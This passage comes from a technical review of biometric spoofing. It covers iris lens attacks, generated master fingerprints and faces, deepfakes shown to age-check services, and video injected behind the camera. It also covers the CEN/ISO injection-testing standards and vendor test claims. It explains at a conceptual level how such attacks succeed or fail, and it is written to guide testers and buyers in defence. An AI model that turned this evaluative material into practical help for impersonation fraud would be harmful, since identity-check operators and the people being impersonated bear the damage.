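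Descriptions in words gave more encouraging results. In *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*, Piland, Dowling and colleagues (2026) showed 224 iris images, including seven attack types, to two language models that accept pictures, and asked each model for a score between 0 (normal) and 1 (attack). Some prompts were a single question, while others set out a method of examination or added human examiners' descriptions of telltale features, such as misplaced reflections or odd eyelashes.

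With expert-informed prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than both a specialised network and the human examiners. Llama 3.2-Vision came close to the humans and can run on an organisation's own computers, which matters because the consent forms for many iris collections do not allow researchers to send the images to a public service.

The test is small, and it does not show that the models can find a wholly unfamiliar attack, since the descriptions told them what to look for. Piland and colleagues do not propose replacing specialised detectors at busy sites. A language model could more plausibly give a second opinion on the few cases that staff would otherwise examine by eye. Both models have successors that may do better.

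### Degraded images, and results that cannot be ranked

Mild losses of image quality raised error rates less than unfamiliar lenses did. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero added noise, blur and compression to their test images, each at two strengths, and kept the detection threshold fixed. On average, their best network's miss rate for unfamiliar lenses rose only from 47.7% to 48.5%, and its false alarm rate from 31.8% to 32.8%. The switch to unfamiliar lenses had added 17 percentage points. But a network this inaccurate has less accuracy to lose than a good one, so the result may not apply to a commercial detector.

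The 2026 studies agree that success with familiar attacks is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones, and that a change that helps with one attack often hurts with another. Their figures for textured lenses look as if they could be compared, but they measure different things:

| Source | What was unfamiliar | Result for textured lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | The whole class | Both errors near 50% |
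| Dowling and colleagues | Lenses on living eyes, though prints of them stayed in training | 86% to 92% missed, with 1% of genuine eyes flagged |
| Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero | Some kinds of lens | 48% missed, with 32% of genuine eyes flagged |
| LivDet-Iris 2025 | Newer lenses | 99.99% accuracy for the winner |

The first two studies show how detectors perform when their developers have never collected such lenses. No serious vendor is in that position today, so the last two rows are closer to what a buyer faces. Their results differ enormously. The third row tested tiny research networks, whereas Dermalog's detector is a commercial product, and we can't tell from its score how similar its training lenses were to those in the test.

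Training only on genuine eyes does not yet work well enough either. *Diff-IrisPAD*, which does this, had an average error of 30.5%, which is far from usable but better than the 49.2% of an earlier method of the same kind.

### Eye disease, surgery and innocent wearers

Cataracts, glaucoma, injuries and eye surgery can change how an iris looks. Flagging a patient who uses the sensor in good faith is a false alarm, but many researchers class diseased eyes as attacks. Anand and colleagues do so in their tests, while making clear that these people are not trying to deceive anyone.

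This labelling can make a fault look like an improvement. In the experiment by Dowling and colleagues, ordinary training let through 94% of the images of diseased eyes, which was counted as a 94% miss rate. One version of SigLIP2 lowered that rate to 56%. This counted as the largest gain in the study, but at a border gate it would mean stopping 44% of such patients instead of 6%. An average over attack types may include disease, and those results belong with the false alarms instead.

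Many people also wear textured lenses for cosmetic or medical reasons. The operator can ask them to remove the lenses, as with protective face masks. There is no similar remedy for people with a damaged iris, and a person with an artificial eye may have no other iris to scan, so these users need another way to identify themselves.

Testers should recruit people with common eye conditions, including some who have had surgery, and report false alarms for this group separately. If a test flags none of 60 patients, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

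### Old images and new sensors

Good scores on old public datasets are weak evidence of how well a sensor on sale today resists attack. Tinsley and colleagues observe that researchers reached almost perfect results on earlier LivDet-Iris tests, but errors returned with each new test. Dowling and colleagues' network missed 0.7% of attacks in a conventional test with familiar types, before the experiment in which it missed 78% of unfamiliar ones. The network was trained on much less data for that experiment, so the novelty of the attacks does not explain the whole gap.

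These datasets also cover a narrow range of hardware. The same two cameras, the LG 4000 and the IrisGuard AD100, took Notre Dame's contact lens pictures for collections dated 2013 and 2015, and images from both appear again in the competition tests of 2020 and 2023. A current product may have different lamps and optics, and may use several frames where the dataset has one picture.

A new sensor can make detection easier. *SpectraIrisPAD* (2025) adapted a foundation model to images taken at several wavelengths. After training on one kind of artefact, the model had an error of 4.5% on the others at the balanced threshold, where it missed attacks and rejected genuine users at equal rates. CLIP's error was 48.2%. But the model's average error was 16.3% at the threshold the researchers applied. A rival method had an error of 6.8% at the balanced threshold but let through 54% of attacks at its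 applied threshold. Buyers therefore need to know a product's errors at the setting it ships with.

Complete devices have had little public testing. LivDet-Iris was open to them from the start, but nobody entered one until 2025, when only Dermalog did.

A poor score on old images is still a good reason to reject a product, because attackers can use old attacks too. A product that scores well needs a further test on the actual device. If the system must stop people from concealing their identity, volunteers should wear textured lenses from several manufacturers, including brands released after the vendor last trained its detector, and the tester should report the miss rate for each brand.

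## Generative models and physical copies shown to a sensor

Someone has to turn a generative model's output into an object or show it on a display before a sensor can record it. Generative models therefore help much more with some parts of a presentation attack than with others.

An impersonation attack may need up to four things: a record of the target's biometric trait, any details missing from that record, an object or display to present the copy, and a suitable response if the system issues a challenge.

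Successful published attacks also differ in what they defeated. A generated image may match someone's stored record, pass PAD, or get a person accepted by a complete device or service. The best-known results cover only the matcher, and the tests often used no camera.

### Doing without a record of the target

Photographs of faces were easy to find long before generative models. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that software now needs only a single public photo to swap one face for another in live video. Fingerprints are harder to obtain, so researchers have asked whether an attacker could succeed without the victim's print.

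*DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) trained a generator on fingerprint images and searched its output for prints that matched as many people as possible. Such prints exploit the small sensors in phones, which record only part of a finger and compare it with several stored partial prints. The test set held 12 partial prints for each of 360 people, and matching any one of the 12 counted as a success.

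The table shows the share of people matched by prints generated from phone-style sensor images. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated probability that a stranger's print matches a person. This is 1 − (1 − *f*)¹² if the print has a probability *f* of matching each partial print and the 12 comparisons are independent.

| Matcher | False match rate 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in the search | 1.1% | 22.5% | 76.7% |
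| An older matcher | 0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| A newer commercial matcher | 0.8% | 3.6% | 25.3% |
| A stranger's print, calculated | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11.4% |

At the middle setting, the master print matched about 19 times as many people as a stranger's print would on the matcher it was tuned for, but only two to three times as many on other matchers. The exception was a print generated from inked fingerprints, which matched 23% of people on the older matcher but only 0.8% on the newer one. At the strictest setting, even the tuned print matched only four people.

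Bontrager and colleagues obtained these results against matchers by comparing image files, without an artificial finger, a sensor or a detector. If PAD passed 10% of the artefacts made from such a print, and passing PAD did not affect whether they matched, the 22.5% success rate would fall to about 2%.

Later work suggests that the danger comes from the search and not from the generator alone. In *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022), ten untuned generated prints matched more than half of the users at a false match rate of 1%, but only 7% of users at a rate of 0.1% and 0.1% of users at a rate of 0.01%. If those users also had 12 partial prints each, ten fingers from strangers would have matched at least as many of them.

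*PrintListener* (2024) reports higher success with prints made for each of three broad ridge patterns. Within five tries, these prints matched 49% to 54% of users at a false match rate of 0.1%, and 8% to 10% at 0.01%. Success was much lower on complete fingerprints than on partial ones. A stricter threshold and a larger sensor are therefore useful defences even before PAD.

### Master faces and their failure to transfer

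The same idea seemed to pose a serious threat to face recognition. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) reports that a single generated face could match more than 20% of the people in a well-known collection of face images.

In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested published master faces from two research groups on six newer face matchers and three larger sets of photographs. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a master face matched at most 0.31% of the people on average, compared with 17% to 22% in the earlier work. The similarity scores looked like those between ordinary strangers. This was true even on the collection that supplied much of the material for the master faces, so the change of matcher probably explains most of the failure.

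Terhörst and colleagues also calculated how well a master face could do against an ideal matcher. A matcher represents each face as a point on a sphere and accepts two faces as a match if their points are close enough. They estimated how many people would fit on the sphere without matching one another, and what share of them one master face could cover. In one example, the share was 12.5% in two dimensions and 7.5% in three. In their calculations for three to ten dimensions, the number of people who would fit grew exponentially, while the number one face could cover grew roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions.

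Real matchers use many more dimensions, so the share should become tiny. This is an extrapolation, and no real matcher separates people perfectly. Still, it is a reason to doubt that more realistic generators would make the attack effective again, because master faces depend on crowded regions in a particular matcher's sphere. Developers already try to spread identities out to improve ordinary accuracy.

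Master faces can still work after being printed or displayed on a screen. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) used two cameras to photograph two master faces, both in print and on a screen, and submitted the photos to two matchers. They counted 19 of 24 combinations as successes, meaning that the master face matched more people than ordinary strangers did.

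However, the matchers were set so loosely that they falsely matched about one stranger in ten, and the highest false match rate for a master face was 20.5%. Nguyen and colleagues had also picked master faces that already worked as digital files. Neither system had PAD, so the experiment shows only that the faces could still match after a camera captured them.

### Filling in missing detail

An attacker may have some of the target's data but no usable picture. *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024) surveys inverse biometrics, which rebuilds a face, fingerprint or iris from the numbers a system has stored. According to the survey, this can turn a software attack into a presentation attack, because an attacker could make a stolen record into something to show to a sensor.

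Generative models have made rebuilt images look more natural, but the attacker must still steal the biometric record and make the physical copy. Tests often leave out making the copy. For example, *Reconstruct Face from Features Using GAN Generator as a Distribution Constraint* (2022) describes sending rebuilt faces as image files to three commercial liveness services.

An iris generated without any record of the target is of little use for impersonation, though it could support an invented identity. *Synthetic Iris Image Databases and Identity Leakage* (2025) describes a generator trained on 1,757 iris images and reports that its output matched none of them. The numerical codes for the generated and real irises differed in 46% of their bits on average, close to the half expected from unrelated eyes.

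Generated irises have deceived both people and software. *Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) notes that good ones can be harder to spot by eye than prints or textured lenses, which leave visible patterns. In the experiment by Piland and colleagues, an expert first called a generated iris normal, then changed the verdict after noticing something odd near the eyelids.

Researchers have tested detectors on generated iris images since at least 2017, when *Synthetic Iris Presentation Attack using iDCGAN* tested an existing detector on equal numbers of real and generated irises. According to the inverse-biometrics survey, generated irises have fooled even leading detectors. Detectors also had high error rates on computer-generated irises in recent LivDet-Iris and leave-one-out tests.

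Almost all of these results are for images fed directly to a detector. To be used in a presentation attack, a generated iris needs a physical form that looks right in near-infrared light. A printed iris would carry traces of printing, which a detector trained on prints might catch, but confirming this inference would take a test with real artefacts and an iris camera. Until then, a high miss rate for generated files is better evidence about injection attacks than about attacks at the sensor.

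### Generated faces on a screen

Faces are the easiest trait to present, because an ordinary screen can show them to an ordinary camera. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) tested ten commercial services that adult websites use to keep children out by estimating a person's age from a selfie. They showed the services several kinds of content on a screen and recorded whether each kind succeeded within three tries.

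| Content on the screen | Services that accepted it |
|---|---|
| Recorded video of an adult | 5 of 10 |
| Still photograph of an adult | 4 of 10 |
| Live deepfake | 3 of 10 |

The three services that accepted deepfakes also accepted every other kind of content, so they apparently had no working check for screens. A fourth accepted photographs and recorded video but rejected the deepfakes. In this study, therefore, no deepfake got past a screen check that had stopped simpler material.

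One physical reason to expect this is that a screen's reflections and pixel grid do not depend on whether the face on it is real or generated, and a deepfake may add faults of its own. However, three attempts with one set of material are too few to estimate error rates, and a better deepfake might have done as well as the recordings.

The tests covered whole services in real use, which makes them more realistic than tests of a detector alone. But an age check only checks whether a face looks adult, and does not compare it with a particular person's. At a bank, the same deepfake would also have to match the account holder, and the tests did not measure how often it would.

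Generated images can get past a detector more often when an attacker designs them to fool it. *AdvGen* (Patnaik, Chansoriya and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates of up to 82.01% against face PAD with adversarial images in physical form. That figure measures only success against the detectors, not how many of the images would also match their targets or get through a commercial product.

A tester can check whether generated content affects a product's results by showing genuine recordings and deepfakes of the same people on the same screen. Reporting the two as separate species would distinguish the effect of the content from that of the display.

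### Answering a challenge

Unlike a recording, a live face swap can answer an unpredictable challenge, because a person in front of another camera makes the movements while software changes the face. Generators have, in principle, changed the challenge requirement more than the other three.

Firc and colleagues measured how much random challenges still help. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 using one of two programs to swap their faces for someone else's. The researchers inserted the swapped video after the camera, so the experiment tested the quality of the response but not a physical presentation.

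An existing deepfake detector that had not been trained on either program scored the sessions. Its AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when averaged over several random gestures. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The movements evidently exposed faults that did not show in a still face.

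Turning or leaning the head gave some of the highest scores, though the gain was uncertain with so few people. Changes of expression made little difference. Asking people to cover part of the face lowered the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840 against one of the two programs. A challenge that worked against older software may therefore need replacing.

The attacks also took longer to pass the system's checks, by a median of about one second. Response time gave a per-session AUC of 0.732, which is too low to use by itself. Part of the delay came from the software and the video connection, and the researchers had excluded sessions that timed out.

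The complete system missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. That 11% false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a bank, although four errors among six people give only a rough estimate.

If an attacker showed the swapped face on a screen instead, the display would add its own traces and probably some delay. This should make detection easier, but Firc and colleagues did not measure the effect.

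A challenge gives no protection if the system doesn't check the response. Four of the ten age-estimation services asked for a head turn or a change of expression, and all four accepted a still photograph on a screen. Lavermicocca and colleagues add that three of the four always made the same request, so a recording could have contained the right movement. Buyers should ask the tester to include attempts with a wrong response and with no response.

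### Which parts of attack potential fall

The factors used to grade attack potential help to distinguish the parts of an attack that generators make easier from those they do not change. None of the studies above graded the same attack with and without a generator, so most of the table is inference.

| Factor | Likely effect of generators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Falls for making a picture or video, but not for making an object | Mostly inference |
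| Expertise | Falls for editing and animating faces, but not for making good artefacts | Practitioners' opinions and inference |
| Knowledge of the target system | Still valuable | Measured for matchers, where tuned prints and faces transferred poorly |
| Access to the target system | Unchanged | Inference |
| Equipment | Unchanged for screens and for sensors that need special artefacts | Inference |
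| Access to the victim's trait | Falls where one photo can replace a video, with less effect for fingers and eyes | Partly measured |

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) supports the entries for time and expertise. Its participants, who work on preventing abuse of online services, said that attackers now need less skill, and they expected more individual fraudsters as a result. They were describing online harm in general, so this is informed opinion about a related problem, not a measurement of biometric attacks.

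FIDO includes deepfake videos in its easiest level, which implies that a person without special training could prepare some of them in less than a day. This classification is a committee's judgement and doesn't measure how often the videos work.

An image that is easier to make does not necessarily make the whole attack easier, because one demanding factor is enough to raise an attack's FIDO level. If only an artefact that takes an expert or bespoke equipment to make can deceive a sensor, the attack stays at Level C even if the picture on the artefact took a minute to generate. An attack that needed only a picture and a phone was already at the lowest level, so generators cannot lower it further, although they may increase the number of people who try it.

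The physical limits are strongest where the sensor measures something an image lacks, such as capacitance or a response to near-infrared light. To fool these sensors, someone still has to make an object with the right properties, test it and get it to the device.

### Generated attacks as training data

Developers can use the same technology to train detectors. Collecting real attacks is slow because someone has to make each artefact and photograph it. *Towards Data-Centric Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) describes a way to avoid part of this work by adding simulated reflections and moiré patterns to images of faces, so that developers can train a detector on more kinds of screen than they could collect.

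*Synthesizing Iris Images using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) describes two experiments with generated images of iris attacks. In one, researchers trained detectors on 14,970 genuine images and 10,306 generated attack images (6,016 printed eyes, 4,014 textured lenses and 276 artificial eyes). In the other, they added generated images to real attack images to fill out the classes with few examples. They conclude that the generated images can improve detectors.

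Yadav (2025), in *A Multi-domain Image Translative Diffusion StyleGAN for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*, also reports a significant improvement from generated images of genuine eyes, prints and lenses. *Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection* cites earlier work in which generated irises helped detectors generalise, whether used as genuine samples or as extra attacks. Generated irises need not belong to a real person, so they also reduce the need to share images of real people's eyes.

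The main risk is another form of shortcut learning. If every attack in the training set is generated and every genuine image comes from a camera, a network can tell them apart by recognising traces left by the generator. It might then miss a real contact lens, which has no such traces. The first of the two iris experiments has this imbalance, so only a test on real attacks can show whether the detector learned something useful.

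Face data can have the opposite imbalance. SynthASpoof, a public training set, uses generated faces as its genuine examples and photographs of those faces, printed or displayed, as its attacks. *Privacy-Safe Iris Presentation Attack Detection* reports promising results from a 2023 competition in which entrants trained only on this set. But only the attacks had passed through a camera, so a network could learn to treat signs of photography as evidence of an attack and then reject real people. Using generated and photographed images in both classes should reduce this risk. Yadav's generator could help because it produces both genuine and attack images.

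Generated data also does not supply an attack nobody has thought of. A generator trained on prints and lenses produces more prints and lenses, which is useful when examples are scarce. Anand and colleagues found that retraining the whole network on the same examples was not enough either, because iris detectors still failed on unseen attack types.

Developers should report a detector's errors on real attacks and its false alarms, both with and without generated data in its training set. The comparison should include artefacts unlike those the generator learned from. Success on more images from the same generator is weak evidence that the generated data improved the detector.

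### More attacks, or better ones?

Some people in the industry believe generative models are changing physical attacks mainly by increasing their number. Others point out that most attackers still use ordinary photographs and recordings. The largest public set of figures partly supports both views.

Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) covers just over 27 million selfies that the company, which sells identity checks, rejected for reasons related to fraud:

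| | No AI content | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the camera | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Fed in behind the camera | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

The 5.4 million presentation attacks with AI content are the best evidence that the scale of attacks has changed. Persona says that some fraud rings use bots or AI to launch hundreds of thousands of attempts, which one of its staff calls "fraud slop". An attacker who can make that many attempts does not need a high success rate. At a 2% success rate, 1,000 careful attempts would get 20 through, while 100,000 poor ones would get 100 through at a rate of 0.1%.

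Presentation attacks without AI content outnumber those with it by more than three to one, which suggests that generative models have changed little. The age-check results also support this view, since deepfakes shown on a screen worked at fewer services than plain recordings did. If generated faces gave attackers a large advantage at the camera, they would probably be more common and more successful.

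Persona's figures have limits that affect both arguments. They count only attempts the company caught, so they miss the best fakes, which may be more likely to contain AI content. They count every retry, and customers set different thresholds. Persona also treats every selfie in the set as fraudulent, although some probably came from genuine users, especially where real attacks are rare. The figures show that attacks with AI content are numerous, but they cover only early 2026, so they don't show how fast these attacks have grown.

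For faces shown on screens, generators probably affect the scale of attacks most, because they reduce the work per attempt and there is little sign that they raise the chance of success. There is much less evidence for fingerprints and irises. Generated prints and irises have deceived matchers and detectors as image files, but the studies above give no success rate for physical copies against a complete device with PAD.

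## Generative models and false video fed in behind the camera

Generated faces, fingerprints and irises are much less useful to an attacker who has to turn them into a physical object for a sensor to record. An injection attack skips that step by feeding the false image or video directly to the software, which avoids the loss of quality from filming a screen.

### Why a liveness check may find nothing wrong

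PAD looks for traces of a physical copy, such as a screen's pixel grid. An injection attack feeds false video in behind the camera, so these traces are missing. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, points out that leading detectors now catch screens easily, which gives attackers a reason to stop using screens.

An attacker can inject a recording of the account holder from an earlier, genuine session. The skin, the depth cues and even the faint colour changes of the pulse are real, so a detector that scores the recording as a living face classifies the image correctly, even though the person is not there. Training makes the problem worse because the attack samples were pictures of objects and the genuine samples were direct recordings of faces, so an injected recording looks like a genuine sample.

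PAD can still detect some injected material, and CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the European specification, accepts it as one possible defence. But evaluations under the specification include no presentation attacks, so a buyer needs separate tests for injection and presentation attacks.

### How the data get in, and what they contain

The CEN specification distinguishes the attack method, the way false data enter the system, from the attack instrument, the false sample itself. An attack type combines the two. The draft of its international successor, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, divides methods into two families. In the first, the system accepts a false camera as a real one. In the second, the attacker replaces genuine images after the real camera has captured them. Both require some control over the device, so a customer's own phone or computer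 is more exposed than a supervised border gate.

The content can be anything from an honest recording to a person who does not exist, and the useful checks differ:

| Injected content | Example | Checks that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recording | Video from an earlier session | An unpredictable challenge, because the recording cannot respond |
| Altered recording or live video | The victim's face on the attacker's head | Forensic analysis, and challenges that expose faults in the alteration |
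| Wholly generated person | A face that belongs to nobody | Forensic analysis, and the document check, because no genuine document shows that face |

Blocking injection stops all three kinds of content, but only if the developer anticipated the method used. Checks on the content itself don't depend on the method, though they work only on content they can recognise. The ISO/IEC draft recommends doing both, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

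A product sold as a "deepfake detector" addresses only part of this problem. In the Persona figures quoted earlier, about three quarters of the injected selfies contained no AI content, so a search for traces of a generator would have found nothing in most of them.

Loose use of "deepfake" also makes fraud figures hard to compare, because one company may count an injected recording as a deepfake and another may not. Singal (2026), in *Beyond 'deepfake'*, reports that Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo have launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud to give the industry common terms for selfie fraud. The taxonomy will make figures easier to compare only if rival vendors use it in their own counts.

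### Keeping false data out

An app can check whether it or the device has been tampered with by looking for an altered operating system, a simulated phone or a connection that passes through an unexpected intermediary. These checks run on equipment the attacker owns, so the attacker may be able to hide the changes. Developers can also disguise the app's code, but the ISO/IEC draft describes such measures as a way to waste the attacker's time or hide sensitive information, so they make an attack harder without ruling it out. Strict checks can also reject honest customers who use modified phones.

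Virtual camera detection looks for software that poses as a camera. The ISO/IEC draft requires some defence of this kind. Detection is harder in a web browser than in a phone app, because the browser gives the developer less control over the camera. It may also miss a physical device that behaves like an ordinary camera. An alarm does not prove fraud, since some people use virtual cameras to blur their background on video calls.

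Ordinary video calls often lack even this check. According to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks seeks solution to secure live video streams*, DHS found that widely used platforms let someone substitute a virtual camera without the other participants noticing. The department holds immigration interviews and identity checks online, and has been looking for software that alerts people when a call's security changes.

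In signed capture, the camera or a protected part of the device attaches a digital signature to the image, and the server uses it to check that nobody has changed the image since. False data that enter before the device signs still receive a valid signature. An ordinary webcam usually has no key of its own to sign with, and without a signature, according to the draft, an application cannot be sure its data come from a trusted camera.

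Signed capture also does not stop presentation attacks. The operator still needs PAD, because a trustworthy camera can take an authentic picture of a mask.

### Checking the content

An unpredictable challenge is the best defence against recordings made in advance. The system can ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, or it can change the camera's focus and check for the effect in the video. The server should choose the challenge, encrypt the instruction and check the response, because an attacker could tamper with any decision made on the phone.

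A prepared video is less likely to match the challenge when the system has more challenges to choose from. If the system only asks for left then right, or right then left, a single video will fit half the time. The ISO/IEC draft suggests more than a hundred possible sequences. Choosing three different actions in random order from a list of six would give 120.

Even then, the operator has to limit retries. With 100 equally likely orders, an attacker who has prepared ten videos has a 10% chance of having the right one on each try, and a 41% chance of having it at least once in five tries. Live face swaps are a bigger problem because they can respond to any request, although the experiment by Firc and colleagues suggests that movement makes them easier to detect.

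Forensic analysis examines the video itself for traces of manipulation, such as unusual blur around the eyes or mouth. The wrong resolution can also be a clue. This method works best against live alterations, which the draft describes as having many visible defects, but it finds no traces of manipulation in an unaltered recording. It also becomes outdated. NIST's guidance for forensic examiners calls for periodic reassessment against new threats and repeat tests after every software update.

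Each defence has a different gap, so vendors now sell them in combination. In Biometric Update's *IAD procurement testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*, a product manager at Mitek recommends securing the user, device, code, session, data and image together. Each added check can also produce false alarms. If six independent checks each wrongly stopped 1% of genuine users, together they would stop nearly 6%, so the operator has to measure the combination as a whole.

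### Replacing the selfie with a credential

A cryptographic credential can remove the selfie from most transactions. An authority checks a person once and issues a digitally signed record to their phone. When a bank later asks for proof of identity, the phone signs a fresh message with a secret key, and the bank verifies both signatures. An attacker has no face image to replace, and a better generative model does not help forge a signature.

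These credentials shift the risk to the point when they are issued. Carta regards injection as a major threat when citizens enrol in the European Digital Identity Wallet, the EU's planned app for such credentials. An impostor who passed enrolment would hold a genuine credential in someone else's name, and every bank that relied on it would accept the impostor. The same risk arises if people who lose their phone can recover the credential with a selfie. A credential proves only that the right phone is present, so the phone still has to check who is holding it.

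### The European specification and the ISO/IEC draft

CEN approved its specification, CEN/TS 18099, in October 2024 and published it the following month. The specification is provisional and initially valid for three years. After two years, or about now, CEN asks its members whether it can become a full European Standard.

Work on the international version, ISO/IEC 25456, began in January 2025. The first working draft followed that April, and the Serbian standards institute lists 6 June 2025 as the close of comments. ISO's catalogue still listed the project at that stage a year later. The laboratory iBeta expects publication in 2027, according to *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article in Biometric Update. The details below come from the first draft and may change.

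| Level | False samples | Methods of entry | Effort | Attacks the product must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory | Up to 19 points |
| Substantial | At least 10 species | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
| High | At least 15 species | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | 40 points and above as well, unless impractical |

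At the Basic level, a developer can declare conformity without anyone attacking the product, so the label is weak evidence that the product resists attack. At the higher levels, the laboratory has to include some attacks that are not on the developer and evaluator's list of expected threats, which makes it harder to prepare for the exact test. The person-days in the table also cover paperwork, so the time spent on attacks is shorter than those figures.

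The points measure attack potential. The draft uses the same six factors as the BEAT scheme described earlier and adds a seventh, supervision. As in BEAT, evaluators score each factor once for discovering the attack and once for repeating it.

In an invented example, an expert needs ten working days to discover an attack, using specialised equipment but only public information and an easily found photograph. Discovery scores 6 points for time, 5 for expertise and 2 for equipment. If an expert can repeat the attack in two days with the same equipment, that adds 12 points, for a total of 25. If a trained operator watches each session remotely, the total rises to 30, and the attack's rating moves from "Enhanced Basic" to "Moderate/Substantial". The same attack can therefore be rated differently in an unattended app and in a video interview.

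The draft also sets a pass rule, whereas ISO/IEC 30107-3 only requires testers to report error rates. An attack that works once counts as discovered, and one that works again counts as exploited. Evaluators do not calculate an APCER. The system fails if a single attack at or below the level of the evaluation is exploited, even if it stopped hundreds of others.

This suits software because a flaw that lets false video in may work every time once someone has found it, and a success rate averaged across attack methods would hide that. But buyers cannot rank the products that pass, and the result depends heavily on the evaluators' skill and the points they award. A product can pass at the Substantial level even if an attack rated High has defeated it, because the draft treats that attack as a residual risk.

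The draft requires the laboratory to measure an error rate for genuine users over at least 300 legitimate transactions. The rate should match the developer's stated figure, and the recommended maximum is 15%. That maximum is far too high for a bank, which would lose about one honest applicant in seven at that rate.

For complete systems, the draft replaces BPCER with the false non-match rate but keeps the same formula, which counts only genuine users flagged as injection attacks. Read literally, the formula omits genuine users whom the matcher rejects. The editors should correct this before publication.

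ISO/IEC have also approved a separate project on testing and reporting, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*. Recognising manipulated media is a different ability from keeping injected data out.

### What "blocked all" means

In April 2026 the laboratory BixeLab tested Intelligent Liveness, a product from the US company Aware. According to Aware, the product stopped all 600 injection attempts and flagged no genuine user in 300 transactions. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that the attacks used ten types of false sample and four injection methods. Aware says the methods included both virtual and hardware-based ones.

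This result covers 600 attacks. ID Tech Wire describes it as no successful bypass in 900 test scenarios, but 300 of those were genuine users. Ten species would meet the minimum for the Substantial level but not for High, which requires 15.

If the laboratory divided its attempts evenly, it made 60 with each species. If those attempts were independent and all 60 failed, the upper 95% limit on the success rate for that species would be 4.9%. The 300 genuine transactions without an error give a limit of about 1% on BPCER. The limits for the attacks mean little, however, because sending the same file into the same phone by the same method 60 times may only repeat one result. The variety of methods and samples therefore matters more than the total number of attempts.

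A product can achieve a clean result either by keeping the false video out or by receiving it and recognising it as false. iProov (2026) describes a test of the first defence, in which Ingenium Biometric Laboratories tried to inject material into iProov's Dynamic Liveness product. Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* reports that the testers could not find any way in during 40 days.

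That is strong evidence for the outer defence. But the testers never delivered a deepfake to iProov's detector, so the result does not show how well the detector would recognise one if an attacker later found a way in. Under the ISO/IEC draft, laboratories can stop at this point, because they do not need to test false samples if no injection method works in the time available. Buyers should therefore ask how many attacks reached the detector.

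BixeLab carefully limited its claim about another vendor, Advance.AI, to the tests it had run. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* quotes the laboratory as observing no successful bypass "within the scope of executed testing". The samples included morphed images, deepfakes and animated avatars, and the testers tried both iPhone and Android versions. BixeLab also notes that NVLAP, the NIST programme that accredits laboratories, does not yet accredit injection testing to the CEN specification. A laboratory's accreditation for PAD tests therefore gives no assurance about its injection tests.

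Level numbers also need care because they differ between schemes. Level 2 means Substantial in the ISO/IEC draft, but the laboratory's Level 2 corresponds to CEN High in Ingenium Biometrics Laboratories' *FaceTec Ingenium Level 5 Pass Letter* (2025). A buyer should ask for the name of the CEN level and the number of methods and species, and ignore the laboratory's own level number.

The scope of testing also varies by platform. Persona (2026) announced a CEN High result in November for its Android software. The result does not cover applicants who use an iPhone or a web browser, and an attacker can usually choose which platform to use.

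Passing an independent assessment is already becoming common. Burt (2026), in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*, counted eight providers that had passed one by September 2026. A month later, Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reported another pass, in which the product blocked every bypass attempt. These tests can help a buyer exclude untested products, but there is still no trusted public ranking of those that have been tested.

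### The Homeland Security round that opened in September 2026

Comparative government tests could help fill that gap. On 21 September 2026, DHS opened RIVR-2, a new round of its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the new round explicitly targets deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. Earlier rounds focused on physical attacks and ordinary document fraud.

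Companies apply in stages for tests of document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, according to a summary from Newsroom America. The department has also invited applications to share deepfake data. Test sets go out of date as generators change, and vendors and researchers may have samples that a government laboratory lacks. The organisers will have to keep some material secret, or developers could train on the same samples later used to score their systems.

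DHS has set benchmarks for deepfake detection as well as for the established tracks, and Singal reports that DHS plans harder datasets and recurring tests. Recurring tests are especially valuable for deepfake detection because a good score against one year's generators may not hold against the next year's. DHS does not appear to have published any results from this round yet, and it plans to name vendors only in the next round, RIVR-3.

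To interpret the results, buyers will need to know how the deepfakes reached the products. If DHS supplies them as stored files, the test will measure forensic analysis. A high score would not show that a product rejects virtual cameras, and a product that keeps out most false video could be well protected despite a low score.

### How common successful attacks are

Most published figures come from companies that sell defences. Carta quotes a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, from iProov, and a 200% increase in 2023, from the research firm Gartner, but gives no starting number for either. A 783% increase could mean a rise from 100 attacks to 883, or from one million to nearly nine million.

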